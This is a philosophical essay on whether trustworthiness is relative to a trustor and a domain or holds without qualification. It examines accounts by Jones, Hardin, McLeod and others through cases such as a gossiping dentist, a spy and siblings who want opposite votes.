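# Trustworthy to Whom and in What? Relative and Absolute Trustworthiness

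## Trust, trustworthiness and the number of things they relate

A dentist may do excellent work on a patient's teeth and then repeat the patient's secrets to the next patient. Is the dentist trustworthy?

Most philosophers who write about trustworthiness think that a person or an institution is trustworthy to somebody, in some matter, and may not be trustworthy to somebody else or in another matter. Ordinary speech allows people to leave out both qualifications and call a bank, a colleague or a newspaper trustworthy, as if the word named a fact about the thing itself. A minority of philosophers defends trustworthiness without these qualifications. Philosophers have written a great deal about trust but, as Karen Jones remarks in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, surprisingly little about trustworthiness. Readers often have to infer philosophers' views on trustworthiness from their accounts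 of trust, so it helps to distinguish the two first.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude the trustor (A) takes, or something A does, such as handing over the house keys. Trustworthiness belongs to the trustee (B), who may be a person, an institution or a technical system. Carolyn McLeod (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, likewise calls trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property. Ideally the two go together, but this is not guaranteed.

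Suppose an honest and skilful locksmith moves to a town where people will not hire anyone with a foreign accent. Nobody there trusts the locksmith, who is as honest and skilful as before. Jones describes trustworthy people whom others do not trust because of stereotype and prejudice, and she counts this neglect as a form of disrespect. Suppose also that the same townspeople leave their spare keys with a friendly neighbour, who goes through their drawers while they are away. Their trust is misplaced because the neighbour is not trustworthy in this matter, and trusting the neighbour more would not change that.

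Trust and trustworthiness are still connected. Jones compares trust with fear, since fear fits what is dangerous and trust fits people who are trustworthy. But an attitude can fit its object without anyone having good reason to adopt it, and vice versa. If the neighbour had behaved impeccably for ten years, the townspeople had every reason to trust and were unlucky. A traveller who hands a wallet to the first passer-by, who happens to be honest, had no good reason to trust and was lucky. McLeod calls trust "justified" when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and "well-grounded" when its target really is trustworthy. The dispute over relative and absolute trustworthiness is about what B has to be like for trust in B to be well-grounded, and whether one can say so without mentioning A.

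### Trust and reliance

Richard Holton, whom McLeod quotes, describes relying on an event as planning on the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do while having doubts. People rely in this sense on chairs, the weather and alarm clocks. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is.

The usual evidence for a further factor is how people react when trust or reliance fails. Annette Baier observed that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. An alarm clock that fails to ring is a nuisance, but a friend who promised to wake you and didn't bother has let you down. In *On Defining "Reliance" and "Trust"*, de Fine Licht and Brülde (2021) similarly contrast the blame that follows a breach of trust with the disappointment that follows failed reliance, and they think any good definition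 of trust should explain this difference.

Katherine Hawley compares two cases, retold in J. Adam Carter and Mona Simion's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a colleague behaves in almost the same way but you react differently. In the first, a colleague who is bad at judging quantities always brings too much lunch, and you eat the leftovers. If one day there are none, you go hungry but have no complaint. In the second, you and the colleague like eating together, the colleague describes tomorrow's menu, and you say how much you look forward to it. If the colleague then brings nothing, you may reasonably expect an apology. Hawley concludes that there is a commitment only in the second case. Baier would look for goodwill instead. On either view, the colleague's dependable habit of bringing too much food is not enough for trust.

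Betrayal is a good but imperfect mark of the difference. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the family car, half expecting the teenager to misuse it, in the hope that being relied on will bring out better conduct in time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If the teenager dents the car, the parents can hardly claim to have been betrayed, since they half expected it. Paul Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust. In predictive trust, A relies on B and believes that B will come through; in affective trust, A also expects B to come through because B ought to. Only affective trust can be betrayed.

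A similar distinction applies to the trustee, between being trustworthy and being merely reliable. Nearly everyone agrees that a trustworthy B must be competent and willing to do what A counts on B to do. Whether B must also be willing for the right sort of reason is one of the main disputes in the field, and it bears directly on how many things trustworthiness relates.

### Dispositions, and a parcel due at 8 pm

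Reliability and trustworthiness both look like dispositions, not facts about a single occasion. In the standard usage, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a disposition shows itself in a characteristic manifestation under certain stimulus conditions. A fragile glass breaks when struck, and it is still fragile in a cupboard where nobody touches it. Jones treats trustworthiness as a disposition whose stimulus is A's counting on B and whose manifestation is B's coming through. Someone can therefore be trustworthy for a lifetime without ever being tested, which is how the locksmith's case is possible.

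Suppose a friend promises to deliver a parcel by 8 pm and sets out in good time, but a flood closes the only bridge and the parcel arrives the next morning. The friend was disposed to deliver it by 8 pm and remained so while stuck in traffic. The flood masked the disposition, meaning that it stopped the disposition from showing without removing it. *On Dispositional Masks* uses the example of a glass in bubble wrap. The glass stays fragile, and the wrap masks its fragility even if nobody ever drops it.

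A friend might instead set out in good time, stop at a bar and forget the parcel, though nothing external prevented the delivery. One such evening might be a lapse, but a string of them would show that the friend never had the disposition. A courier who means to steal the parcel but delivers it on time because a policeman is watching has shown no disposition worth trusting. Outcomes are only evidence about trustworthiness, and a single outcome is weak evidence.

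Jones adds that B's disposition must be triggered by the fact that A is counting on B, and that B must grasp roughly what A is counting on B for. People who constantly imagine that others are depending on them become meddlesome, while those who never notice repeatedly let others down. This is why, on her account, it can be hard to be trustworthy to someone from a very different culture, even for a person who would come through if they knew when and how.

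The description of the disposition therefore mentions a trustor, but it doesn't follow that trustworthiness is relative to a trustor. Someone has to strike a fragile glass for it to break, yet the glass isn't fragile relative to that person. A key's power to open, by contrast, is relative to particular locks, so we can't say whether a key opens without specifying a lock. Much of the dispute is about whether trustworthiness is more like the fragility of the glass or the power of the key.

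### Counting places

Philosophers mark this contrast by counting places. They call a property "one-place" because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on relations puts it, particular things have properties one by one. "Ann is left-handed" is about Ann alone. "Taller than" is a two-place relation, so "Ann is taller than" is neither true nor false until someone fills the gap with a second name. "Between" takes three places, since one town lies between two others. The order of the names also matters. If Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is not taller than Ann.

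A relation need not be a matter of opinion. It is as much a fact that Ann is taller than Ben as that she is left-handed, and a tape measure can settle it. The relativist view of trustworthiness holds that B can be trustworthy only relative to a trustor, a domain or both. This is a claim about which things trustworthiness relates, so a relativist can consistently think that A is mistaken about whether B is trustworthy to A.

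Let D stand for a domain of interaction, meaning a sphere of activity in which A might count on B, such as dental work or keeping secrets. Trustworthiness then comes in three forms:

- one-place: B is trustworthy;
- two-place: B is trustworthy to A;
- three-place: B is trustworthy to A in D.

The three-place form is true of the dentist, the patient and dental work, but false of the same dentist and patient when the domain is secrets. One can test whether the form needs a place for the trustor A by changing A while keeping B and D fixed. If this ever turns a true statement false, the place is needed. The same test works for the domain D, with A and B fixed. If neither change ever made a difference for any trustee, one could remove both places without losing anything.

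Jones gives a worked-out three-place definition. B is trustworthy with respect to A in D if and only if B is competent in D and, if A were counting on B in D, would take that fact as a compelling reason to act. Other considerations may occasionally outweigh a compelling reason, but not easily. When a trustworthy B fails to deliver, B can offer the excuse that something interfered or that something more pressing came up.

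Philosophers also count the places in trust, and their counts do not exactly match those for trustworthiness. Russell Hardin writes of A trusting B to do X, Baier of A trusting B with some valued thing, and others of A trusting B in a domain. There is also the form in which A simply trusts B, and philosophers dispute which of these forms is basic. Some writers recognise a one-place trust, "A trusts", which describes a person who trusts people in general, and de Fine Licht and Brülde mention proposals with as many as five or six places. Because the single place in "A trusts" is for the trustor and the one in "B is trustworthy" is for the trustee, an argument that people can be trusting in general does not support the idea that they can be trustworthy in general.

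### Person and trustor, or person and deed

"Two-place trustworthiness" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. It usually means a relation between a person, B, and a trustor, A, as when a woman is trustworthy to her sister. But Jones also uses the label for a relation between B and an action, Z, as in "B is trustworthy with respect to Z". It is safest to keep "two-place" for the relation between B and A, and to call the other notion person-and-deed trustworthiness.

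Jones finds the person-and-deed notion in the work of the sociologist Diego Gambetta. In a 1988 chapter, Gambetta defined trust as "a certain level of subjective probability" that A assigns to B performing a particular action, before A can monitor it and in a setting where B's action affects what A does. On this account, calling B trustworthy implies that B is likely enough to do something that benefits us, or at least does not harm us, for us to consider cooperating. Economists have worked with similar ideas. *Contextual Trust* (2023) takes from the economics literature a definition of trust as the expectation of good, or at least not bad, outcomes from what another party will do under uncertainty.

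The probability could be A's own estimate or the real likelihood that B will do Z. If it is A's estimate, the townspeople's prejudice makes the locksmith untrustworthy, since they think the locksmith is unlikely to work honestly. This conflates trust with trustworthiness. If it is the real likelihood, their prejudice doesn't make the locksmith untrustworthy, but B's trustworthiness then depends only on B's psychology and the deed. Jones reads the account in the second, more charitable way and bases her objection on that reading.

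Any motive strong enough to produce Z is then sufficient, and Jones lists fear, habit, vanity, virtue, self-interest and goodwill. The trustor is no longer part of the relation, since B might do Z without any thought that somebody depends on it. Jones calls the notion "explanatorily idle". People who are "trustworthy with respect to Z" need have nothing in common except being apt to do Z, so the label supports no generalisation about them and explains their actions only in the empty sense that they did Z because they were apt to. Nor could there be a theory of how to make people more trustworthy, since there would be no one thing to encourage.

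Jones illustrates the worry with an episode from *The Brothers Karamazov*, borrowed from Hardin and used against Hardin's own account. The merchant Trifonov repeatedly borrows army money from an officer and repays it, and both men profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the last loan and denies that there was any arrangement. Until then, a probability estimate based on Trifonov's record would have been excellent. But it would not have predicted what he did once repaying no longer benefited him, because it left out his reasons for repaying.

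Gambetta could make two replies to Jones's objection. First, the words "for us" make the notion depend partly on the trustor. Odds of nineteen in twenty may be good enough for lending a novel but not for lending the deposit on a house, and a nervous lender will want better odds than a bold one. Second, prediction is useful too. People use talk of dispositions to predict as well as to explain, and a person deciding whether to lend money may care only about getting it back. Both replies have some force, but neither quite meets the objection. Setting the acceptable odds does not make the trustor someone to whom B responds, and an insurer could set odds for a bridge in the same way. The person-and-deed notion seems a decent account of reliability, but Jones's objection counts against it as an account of what trustworthiness adds.

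In any case, person-and-deed trustworthiness would not give a plain yes or no about the dentist, because it drops A but keeps Z. The dentist would be trustworthy with respect to filling teeth and untrustworthy with respect to keeping quiet. The one-place form requires dropping the deed or domain as well.

The statement "B is trustworthy", with nothing added, may be complete, elliptical or confused. It is complete if it is true or false as it stands, like "the church is built of stone". B may then be trustworthy simpliciter, or without qualification, as the absolutist view holds a trustee can be. The statement is elliptical if it resembles "the church is on the left", said by one walker to another going the same way. The speaker has left out a trustor or a domain that the listener can supply. The statement is confused if the speaker is like a walker who insists that the church is on the left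 whichever way anyone is facing. Such a speaker has mistaken a relation for a property, and naming a trustor or a domain would not capture what they meant.

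## Trustworthy to whom: the argument from different trustors

When Sarah counts on Jane to feed the cat or keep quiet about an illness, Jane does it. Jane doesn't do the same for Bill, so any trust he puts in her is misplaced. Most people are somewhat like Jane. They are trustworthy to a few friends and relatives but would hesitate to say they are trustworthy to everybody.

This ordinary fact is enough to start an argument against trustworthiness simpliciter:

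1. If trustworthiness had no place for a trustor, then replacing one trustor with another, while keeping the trustee and the domain the same, would never change whether the trustee was trustworthy.
2. B is trustworthy to someone in a domain only if B is disposed to come through when that person counts on B in it.
3. Some trustees have this disposition towards one person and lack it towards another, in the same domain.
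4. So replacing the trustor sometimes does make a difference, and trustworthiness has a place for a trustor.

The first premise only defines what it means for a place to be missing. Almost everyone in the field can accept some version of the second, because it leaves open why B does what B is trusted to do. An absolutist will examine the third most closely, and may suspect that Jane's two records come from different kinds of task. Perhaps Sarah asks her for easy things and Bill asks her for hard ones.

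Even when the task is the same, someone can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. Suppose Bill needs someone to collect a parcel before the depot shuts. If he asks Jane, she forgets. If he asks Sarah, who is busy and asks Jane, then Jane collects it. The example also shows that trustworthiness is not transitive, since Sarah is trustworthy to Bill and Jane is trustworthy to Sarah, but Jane is not trustworthy to Bill. A friend's good experience with someone is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the person will be trustworthy to you.

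Trustworthiness still depends on the trustor even if we include her in the domain, for example by saying that Jane is trustworthy in "doing things for Sarah". The relation then has one fewer place, but anyone wondering whether to rely on Jane would still have to find out what their relationship to her is.

Jane's case shows that trustworthiness relates a trustee to a trustor, but it leaves open that somebody else might stand in this relation to everyone. Such a person could fairly be called trustworthy without qualification, just as Ann can be called the tallest person in the room if she is taller than everyone else there. A relativist who wants to exclude this possibility needs a reason why nobody could be trustworthy to everyone.

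### Hardin: an interest in some people's interests

One possible reason comes from asking why Jane treats Sarah and Bill so differently. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin argued that a trustworthy person has an interest in serving the trustor's interests. In a passage quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust, he tells the trustee that "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". The trustee does this because they want the relationship to continue. Jane wants to stay friends with Sarah, so Sarah's interests have become partly her own, but she has no such stake in Bill.

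The encapsulation is only partial. Jane's friendship with Sarah gives her reason to feed the cat as she said she would, but not to reorganise Sarah's finances, since meddling where Sarah expects nothing of her would strain the friendship. Not every interest counts, either. As Henry Farrell notes in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Hardin does not call it trust when A can rely on B only because A is holding a gun to B's head.

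If Hardin is right, people will normally be trustworthy to some and not to others, because relationships take time and nobody can want to keep one up with everybody. His account also predicts that B will stop being trustworthy to A when B no longer has any use for the relationship.

Jones challenges this last prediction with the example of Trifonov, the merchant who kept the last loan once the officer's posting ended. Hardin can reply that the encapsulated-interest account gets the ending right, but Jones's complaint is about the earlier period, when Trifonov was trustworthy to the officer on Hardin's account.

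In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones asks what Trifonov was responding to in those years. To take something as a reason, in her sense, is to give it a justifying role in deciding what to do. People can give "he's counting on me" that role for different background reasons, one out of friendship and another because a conscientious doctor responds to patients in this way. A frightened clerk, by contrast, keeps careful track of what the boss expects only because failing to do it will bring punishment. If the clerk knows that no punishment can follow on some occasion, the boss's expectations stop mattering, although the clerk is as afraid of the boss as ever. Jones thinks self-interest resembles this fear. The officer's expectations mattered to Trifonov only because meeting them was profitable, and he stopped meeting them when it no longer was.

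How much this weakens Hardin's account depends on what we use the word "trustworthy" for. Someone deciding whether to hand over next month's money can reasonably ask what the borrower would lose by keeping it. But it sounds wrong to say that the officer lost a trustworthy partner when the posting ended, because the officer never had one.

Both accounts refer to the trustor, but they differ over how many people one person could be trustworthy to. Hardin's limits B's trustworthiness to the particular people B wants to keep dealing with. Jones's conscientious doctor might respond to any patient who walked in, and Jones denies that trustworthiness needs a continuing relationship, shared values or any goodwill beyond the responsiveness itself. This makes her fairly hopeful about trust between strangers in large cities. But she holds that people cannot be trustworthy in the service of ends they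 actively reject.

Carolyn McLeod sets a stricter limit. According to Matthew Bennett's *Demoralising Trust*, McLeod holds that when we trust people, we credit them with moral integrity and also expect that what they stand for is similar enough to what we stand for. A pharmacist who believes that contraception is wrong, and acts on that belief, treats all customers alike, on principle, but only some of them can count on getting what their doctor prescribed. The pharmacist is therefore trustworthy to some customers and not to others, because they need different things from the pharmacist.

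None of this proves that a person trustworthy to everyone is impossible. Such a person is very unlikely on Hardin's account, but on Jones's account a sufficiently responsive B might be trustworthy to a great many people.

### When people count on B for opposite things

Conflict between trustors makes a better argument because it doesn't depend on B's affections or on how many relationships B can maintain. In one case from the literature, a terrorist trusts a driverless car to drive into a crowd. If the car does so, it fulfils the terrorist's trust but fails the pedestrians. If it agrees but takes the terrorist to the nearest police station instead, the reverse is true.

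The pedestrians count on this car in Jones's sense, even if they have never thought about it. You count on something when you plan around an expectation and would be worse off if that expectation failed, and anyone who crosses a road does this with the traffic.

Suppose that A1 counts on B to do something and A2 counts on B not to do it. B cannot satisfy both, so if being trustworthy to someone requires doing what that person counts on B to do, B cannot be trustworthy to both. Whatever B does, someone could be counting on B not to do it, so not even a saint with unlimited time and energy could be trustworthy to every possible trustor.

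The argument is weaker for actual trustors, because their demands may happen to agree. If only sailors depend on a lighthouse keeper, and they all depend on the keeper for a working light, the keeper may never face conflicting demands. Whether a trustee can be trustworthy to everyone who actually relies on it therefore depends on who those people are and what they want.

A second case from the same literature, a military drone that fights for a blue force against a red force, is less clear-cut. The drone is trustworthy to the blue soldiers, who count on it for cover, and not to the red soldiers. But the red soldiers do not count on its help, since they expect it to fire at them. The drone may therefore be trustworthy to everyone who actually trusts it. On a dispositional account, however, its trustworthiness also depends on what it would do if a confused red soldier did count on it for cover.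 It would give none, so it is not trustworthy to that soldier. This does not show that the drone has misled anyone, and some defenders of the absolutist view exploit this gap by pointing out that a trustee can decline trust it will not fulfil.

Another way to resist the argument is to deny that the terrorist is a trustor. Philosophers have a related puzzle about the confidence trickster, who expects a good-natured victim to respond to the trickster's dependence. That looks more like exploitation than trust. Some of the philosophers Bennett discusses explain the difference by saying that A trusts B only if A could properly feel betrayed when B fails, and a disappointed trickster could not. The terrorist outside the police station seems to have no better grounds for feeling betrayed. In that case, the terrorist was never a trustor, so the car did not let a trustor down by driving to the police.

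This reply faces a problem, because wicked people do seem to trust one another. Bennett gives the example of networks of political corruption, and observes that a theory would be implausible if it had to deny that their members can trust one another to do corrupt things. In any case, conflicts can arise without wicked trustors. Suppose three siblings inherit a house and vote on whether to sell it. The eldest, who needs the money for an operation, counts on the youngest to vote for selling. The middle one, who lives in the house, counts on the youngest to vote against. Whichever of them loses the vote may feel let down, and excluding bad trustors doesn't resolve the conflict, because neither is asking for anything wicked.

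The real weakness in the argument is the step from deeds to dispositions. B cannot come through for both siblings on the same occasion, but trustworthiness is a disposition, and one thing can have two dispositions that it could never show together. A swing door opens inwards when pushed from outside and outwards when pushed from inside. If two people push at once with equal force, the door stays shut but keeps both dispositions. Each push masks the door's disposition to open in response to the other, as the flood masked the friend's disposition to deliver a parcel on time.

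The youngest sibling may be like the door. Suppose the youngest would have backed either older sibling if the other had not been counting on the opposite vote. Then the youngest is disposed to come through for each of them, and it was bad luck that both needed the vote on the same day. It seems harsh to call the youngest untrustworthy to the sibling who lost. So the impossibility argument works only if trustworthiness requires B actually to do what people count on B to do, and a dispositional account need not require that.

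### The spy, and whether trustworthiness is a virtue

Jones gives a case in which the opposed demands don't result from accidental timing. A spy for a liberation army has infiltrated the command of a genocidal enemy. The army counts on the spy to help stop the killing, while the enemy counts on the spy to help carry it out. To be trustworthy to the army, the spy has to be untrustworthy to the enemy.

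Jones uses the case to decide whether trustworthiness is a virtue. We can call a person brave without saying to whom, so if trustworthiness is a virtue, we would naturally expect to be able to call a person trustworthy without naming a trustor.

Jones thinks the usual case against calling trustworthiness a virtue is too weak. That case is that trustworthiness can serve evil ends, and that we sometimes ought to betray people who trust us for such ends. But courage can also serve evil ends. An honest person may be obliged to lie, and a spy who routinely lies to the enemy might still claim to be honest.

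Jones's own objection to counting trustworthiness as a virtue is sharper. Justice can override both honesty and trustworthiness, since it can require us to lie or to let down someone who is counting on us. But trustworthiness can itself require us to let someone down, as it does in the spy's case, whereas we can't make sense of honesty itself requiring a lie. Jones calls the supposed virtue "potentially inwardly riven" because its characteristic reason, "he's counting on me", can conflict with the same reason when it comes from somebody else.

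The contrast seems right. Truths are always consistent with one another, so an honest person can tell every questioner the truth without contradiction. But different people may count on B for incompatible things, because they never had to agree on what to expect.

Other virtues also produce conflicts, but Jones thinks these are milder. A benevolent person may have two patients and only enough medicine for one, but more medicine would remove the conflict. No additional resources would let the spy both advance a genocide and stop it. Loyalty seems closer to trustworthiness, since loyalties can be opposed in principle. But if loyalty means keeping faith with a commitment, people who find two commitments irreconcilable can withdraw from one, after which they can't be disloyal to it. The spy can't end the enemy's expectations this way, because they belong to the enemy and persist whatever the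 spy has privately decided.

By the letter of Jones's definition, the spy might be trustworthy to the enemy general as well as to the army. The definition requires A's counting on B to be a compelling reason for B, but allows other considerations to outweigh it sometimes. A spy who has served on the general's staff for years might feel the pull of the general's dependence and give it real weight each time, but still be moved more by the thought of the victims, since stopping a genocide is a serious reason to let the general down.

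That verdict can't be right, and Jones's remarks on excuses suggest a way to avoid it. She has in mind abnormal circumstances that create a more pressing reason than usual. The spy doesn't need abnormal circumstances. Even on an ordinary day, the general's dependence never moves the spy to do what the general's campaign needs, and the spy does it only to keep up the disguise. A consideration that is always overridden in a domain is not a compelling reason in that domain, however much it pains someone to override it. Most real spies are probably less tormented and closer to Trifonov. They follow the general's expectations closely because their cover depends on it.

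The same spy could still be trustworthy to the general about a gambling debt or a sick child, where the war gives no reason to do otherwise. The youngest sibling can be trustworthy to both of the others even about the house, because votes on which those two want opposite things are rare, and at other times the youngest would help either of them. On Jones's definition, then, B can be trustworthy to two people who sometimes want opposite things of B, but not in a domain where their demands are always opposed. This conclusion is weaker than the one the impossibility argument was meant to establish. It still implies that nobody can be trustworthy to all possible trustors in such a domain, because one can always describe a pair like the army and the general.

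*Trustworthiness as a virtue*, a thesis, defends the view Jones rejects, that trustworthiness is a virtue. It treats trustworthiness as a complex disposition that draws on moral and intellectual excellences, which match the commitment and competence we look for in trustworthy people. A defender of this view might answer the spy case by saying that a person with good judgement knows whose expectations deserve a response. On this view, the general's expectations don't deserve one, so the spy is no less trustworthy for failing the general.

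This answer restricts who can count as a trustor. Jones makes a related point about the philosopher Nancy Potter, whose "full trustworthiness" lacks the three-place structure but requires a commitment to a particular set of egalitarian values. Jones thinks that Potter has described a person who is trustworthy to those who share such values. On this reading, Potter's account does include a trustor, but one who must meet a moral condition. Such a condition does not help the youngest sibling, who faces two decent people with decent requests.

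### In the eye of the beholder?

The car case can tempt people to a more drastic conclusion, that trustworthiness is subjective rather than a property of the car. They reason that a property of the car would stay the same from every perspective, but its trustworthiness seems to change between the terrorist's perspective and the pedestrians'.

The word "perspective" is ambiguous here. It can mean the position of someone who is counting on the car, or the opinion of someone who is judging it. The verdict changes with who is counting on the car, but not with who is judging it. The terrorist, the pedestrians and a coroner could all agree on two facts, that the car that drove to the police station did what the pedestrians were counting on it to do, and that it didn't do what the terrorist was counting on it to do.

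Misplaced trust gives an even simpler test. Bill may be sure that Jane will collect his parcel and still be wrong.

The words "relational", "extrinsic" and "subjective" mean different things, though people often use them loosely here. A property is relational if having it consists in standing in some relation to something else, as being an aunt does. It is extrinsic if an exact duplicate of the thing that has it could lack it. It is subjective if somebody's opinion or feeling about a thing determines whether the thing has it, as your feelings determine which song is your favourite.

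Jennifer McKitrick's work on dispositions shows how something can be extrinsic without being subjective. She argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, such as a key's power to open a particular door. If the landlord changes the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself has not changed. An exact duplicate would still open a corresponding door whose lock had not been changed. Weight is another of her examples, since the same suitcase presses less on a scale on the Moon than on Earth. These dispositions don't depend on anyone's opinion, so a tenant's certainty that the old key still works will not make it open the door.

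Metaphysicians disagree about whether to call such powers extrinsic dispositions. Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017) rejects McKitrick's definition, partly because we tend to think that an object would keep its dispositions even in a world that contained nothing else. Park lists Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis among those who hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. Someone who holds this view could say that the key's real disposition is to turn locks of a certain shape, and that the key kept this disposition when the door changed. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) offers a way to describe how the key and the door interact. Dispositions can come in pairs, with x disposed to respond to y, and y to x, in a joint response. On either description, whether this key opens this door is a fact about both the key and the door, so the relativist about trustworthiness can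 use the comparison without taking a side.

Trustworthiness to a particular trustor may be relational without being extrinsic. Jane's readiness to help Sarah is plausibly a fact about Jane's own psychology, which an exact duplicate of Jane would share. On Hardin's account, however, trustworthiness to a particular trustor can be extrinsic, because it depends on what Jane stands to gain from the friendship. If Sarah decides to emigrate and break off contact, Jane may no longer have anything to gain, even before she hears the news. Jones's requirement that B grasp what A is counting on B for can also make trustworthiness extrinsic. If Sarah stops asking for help and begins to hint, and Jane is bad at picking up hints, Jane will miss much of what Sarah is counting on her for. She then becomes less trustworthy to Sarah without having changed herself.

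Sarah's habits and wishes are part of her mind, so in a sense Jane's trustworthiness to Sarah does depend on Sarah's mind, but we still need to ask which parts of it matter. An example from *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People* (Shemmer, 2025) is useful here. Limor entrusts Deedee with a package for the Clarkes, but a house-sitter opens the door, and Deedee must decide whether to hand it over. Limor gave no instructions for this, and nobody could give instructions for everything that might go wrong. Even a blanket rule to bring back any package she couldn't deliver would be a bad one if Deedee found a bomb attached to it, timed to go off soon after she reached Limor.

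Shemmer considers five standards for what a trustworthy person does in such circumstances when they cannot ask. Shemmer rejects four of them: that any action is as trustworthy as any other, that Deedee should complete the task as best she can, that she should do what morality requires, and that she should do whatever is best for Limor's well-being. Shemmer refines and defends the fifth, that Deedee should act as Limor would have wanted her to act to achieve Limor's aim, had Limor foreseen the situation.

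If this is right, the trustworthy way to carry out the same errand can depend on who sent Deedee. Limor might be glad for the house-sitter to take the package, or might want it back because it contains confidential papers. The trustworthy choice depends on Limor's aims and wishes, not on Limor's opinion of Deedee. If Limor hears only that the Clarkes never got the package, Limor may wrongly conclude that Deedee was careless, even though Deedee did exactly what Limor would have wanted.

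A trustor's opinion can still help cause someone to become trustworthy. Jones notes that showing trust is sometimes enough to draw out trustworthiness, because people respond when they see that someone depends on them. If Bill kept treating Jane as someone he could count on, she might begin to collect his parcels. His belief would then have helped to make itself true. Until then it would be false, and Bill would do better to rely on Sarah.

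## Trustworthy in what: the dentist, the spouse and the limits of competence

Sarah can count on Jane to feed the cat and keep quiet about an illness. Asking Jane to rewire the kitchen would be a mistake, even though only the task has changed and Jane is just as fond of Sarah. So if Jane is trustworthy to Sarah with the cat but not with the wiring, trustworthiness is relative to a domain.

The example of the dentist who is good with teeth but bad at keeping secrets comes from *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness* (Smart, Hall and Boniface, 2022), an article on national identification systems that also includes the driverless car and military drone examples. Smart, Hall and Boniface present the dentist as part of the case for the relativist view, which they later resist.

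In *What is Trust?*, the sociologist Blaine Robbins (2016) writes that he might trust his wife to edit a paper or to be faithful, but not to give medical advice or fly a plane. He supposes that her motives towards him are the same in all these matters and that only her ability varies.

Almost anyone can keep quiet, so a dentist who repeats patients' secrets usually lacks the will to keep them, not the ability. Robbins's explanation also doesn't fit everything on his own list. Being faithful takes hardly any skill, so if he trusts his wife to be faithful, he is relying on her motives. A wife who wished him well and edited his papers beautifully might still have an affair. Someone's goodwill towards a person may vary from one task to another.

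In *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, Kirton (2018) describes people who are no longer willing to do what they are still able to do. A music journalist who made her name through good taste becomes jaded and promotes whatever the big labels pay her to. A friend who could look after the cat is too lazy to do it.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) gives an example of each kind in *What we don't understand about trust*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament. She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus, because the teacher may be a bad driver. She would trust her most talkative friend to keep a conversation going but perhaps not to keep a secret. The teacher resembles Robbins's wife and the friend resembles the dentist, except that the friend's talkativeness explains both the strength and the weakness.

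O'Neill judges whether people are trustworthy by their competence, honesty and reliability. Reliability is hard to classify simply as ability or will. She has competent and honest friends whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they forget. These friends know how to post a letter and mean well. We could treat remembering as part of the skill of running errands, or forgetting as a sign that they don't care enough to write a note. Which is right probably depends on whether they also forget things that matter to them.

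Someone could try to keep domains out of trustworthiness by separating will from ability. On this view, trustworthiness is a matter of will alone and competence is a separate question, as when we call someone kind but clumsy. Robbins's wife would then be equally trustworthy in everything on his list, even though she can't fly a plane. This has some appeal, since it would be odd to reproach her for that. Jones agrees that lacking the competence to be trustworthy in many domains doesn't make people ethically deficient. She contrasts this with honesty, where the competence is part of the virtue, so people who can't tell honesty from rudeness haven't yet acquired the virtue.

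But if competence had no part in trustworthiness, trust in a trustworthy person would no longer be well-grounded. A well-meaning person who couldn't fly a plane would count as trustworthy, yet a passenger who trusted them to fly it would crash. In *Probing the Links Between Trustworthiness, Trust, and Emotion* (2016), Robbins includes both competence and will, defining trustworthiness as the trustee's capacity and commitment to fulfil the trustor's goals and desires. Even without competence, trustworthiness would still vary by domain, because the dentist's will also differs from one matter to another.

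### Jones's definition, clause by clause

The first clause of Jones's three-place definition covers ability and requires B to be competent in D. The second covers will and requires that, if A were counting on B in D, B would take this to be "a compelling reason for acting as counted on".

The quoted words are from the version Jones published in 2012. The draft, *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, has only "a compelling reason for action". The longer wording is better because a con man may take the fact that a widow is counting on him to invest her savings as a compelling reason to steal them. Jones clearly never meant to count him as trustworthy, but only the published wording excludes him.

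B has to meet both conditions, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other. A dentist whose fillings fall out within a week is not trustworthy with teeth, however patient they are with frightened people.

The second clause concerns B's psychology, specifically the weight B would give to A's dependence. Jones stays neutral on whether that dependence really is a good reason. The same thought can carry different weight in different domains, even when B's feelings stay the same. Jones imagines distributing public famine relief and setting aside the thought "she's my daughter", which would normally count for a great deal. The daughter of such an official could rely on her parent for a lift to the station but not for an extra sack of grain. The official's will varies with the domain, as the dentist's does, but the official deserves credit for it.

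A discreet dentist treats a patient's dependence as a compelling reason to keep a secret, but not an overriding one. The dentist keeps quiet when the secret would make a good story or when a friend begs to hear it, but may speak up if a patient confides a plan to poison somebody. Jones accepts that her account leaves it vague how much weight a trustworthy person must give to someone's dependence. People may unfairly judge someone to be untrustworthy when that person had a more pressing reason, while others claim to have had such a reason to hide their untrustworthiness. She thinks we should expect these disputes and does not count them against her account.

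Jones calls ordinary people "almost trustworthy" in a great many domains, because they recognise somebody's dependence on them as a reason to act but don't give it enough weight against other things they care about. Kirton's journalist may be one of them. If she still feels a twinge of guilt when she misleads her readers, ending the labels' payments might be enough to make her recommendations honest again. Jones expects any measure that reduces conflicts of interest to help in this way. Such measures wouldn't make Robbins's wife trustworthy as a pilot, because she would first need to learn to fly.

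B's motive for responding doesn't matter to the definition, provided that B treats A's dependence as a reason, but it does seem to matter to trustors. Robbins ran four survey experiments with simulated car repairs and group projects, varying the trustee's apparent motive for being committed. Participants' trust rose most when the trustee seemed to care about the trustor's interests or about everybody's. It rose less when the trustee wanted to keep the relationship going, and least when the motive was outside constraints. These results show what wins people's trust, but a mechanic who fears a lawsuit might still mend the brakes as well as a kind one.

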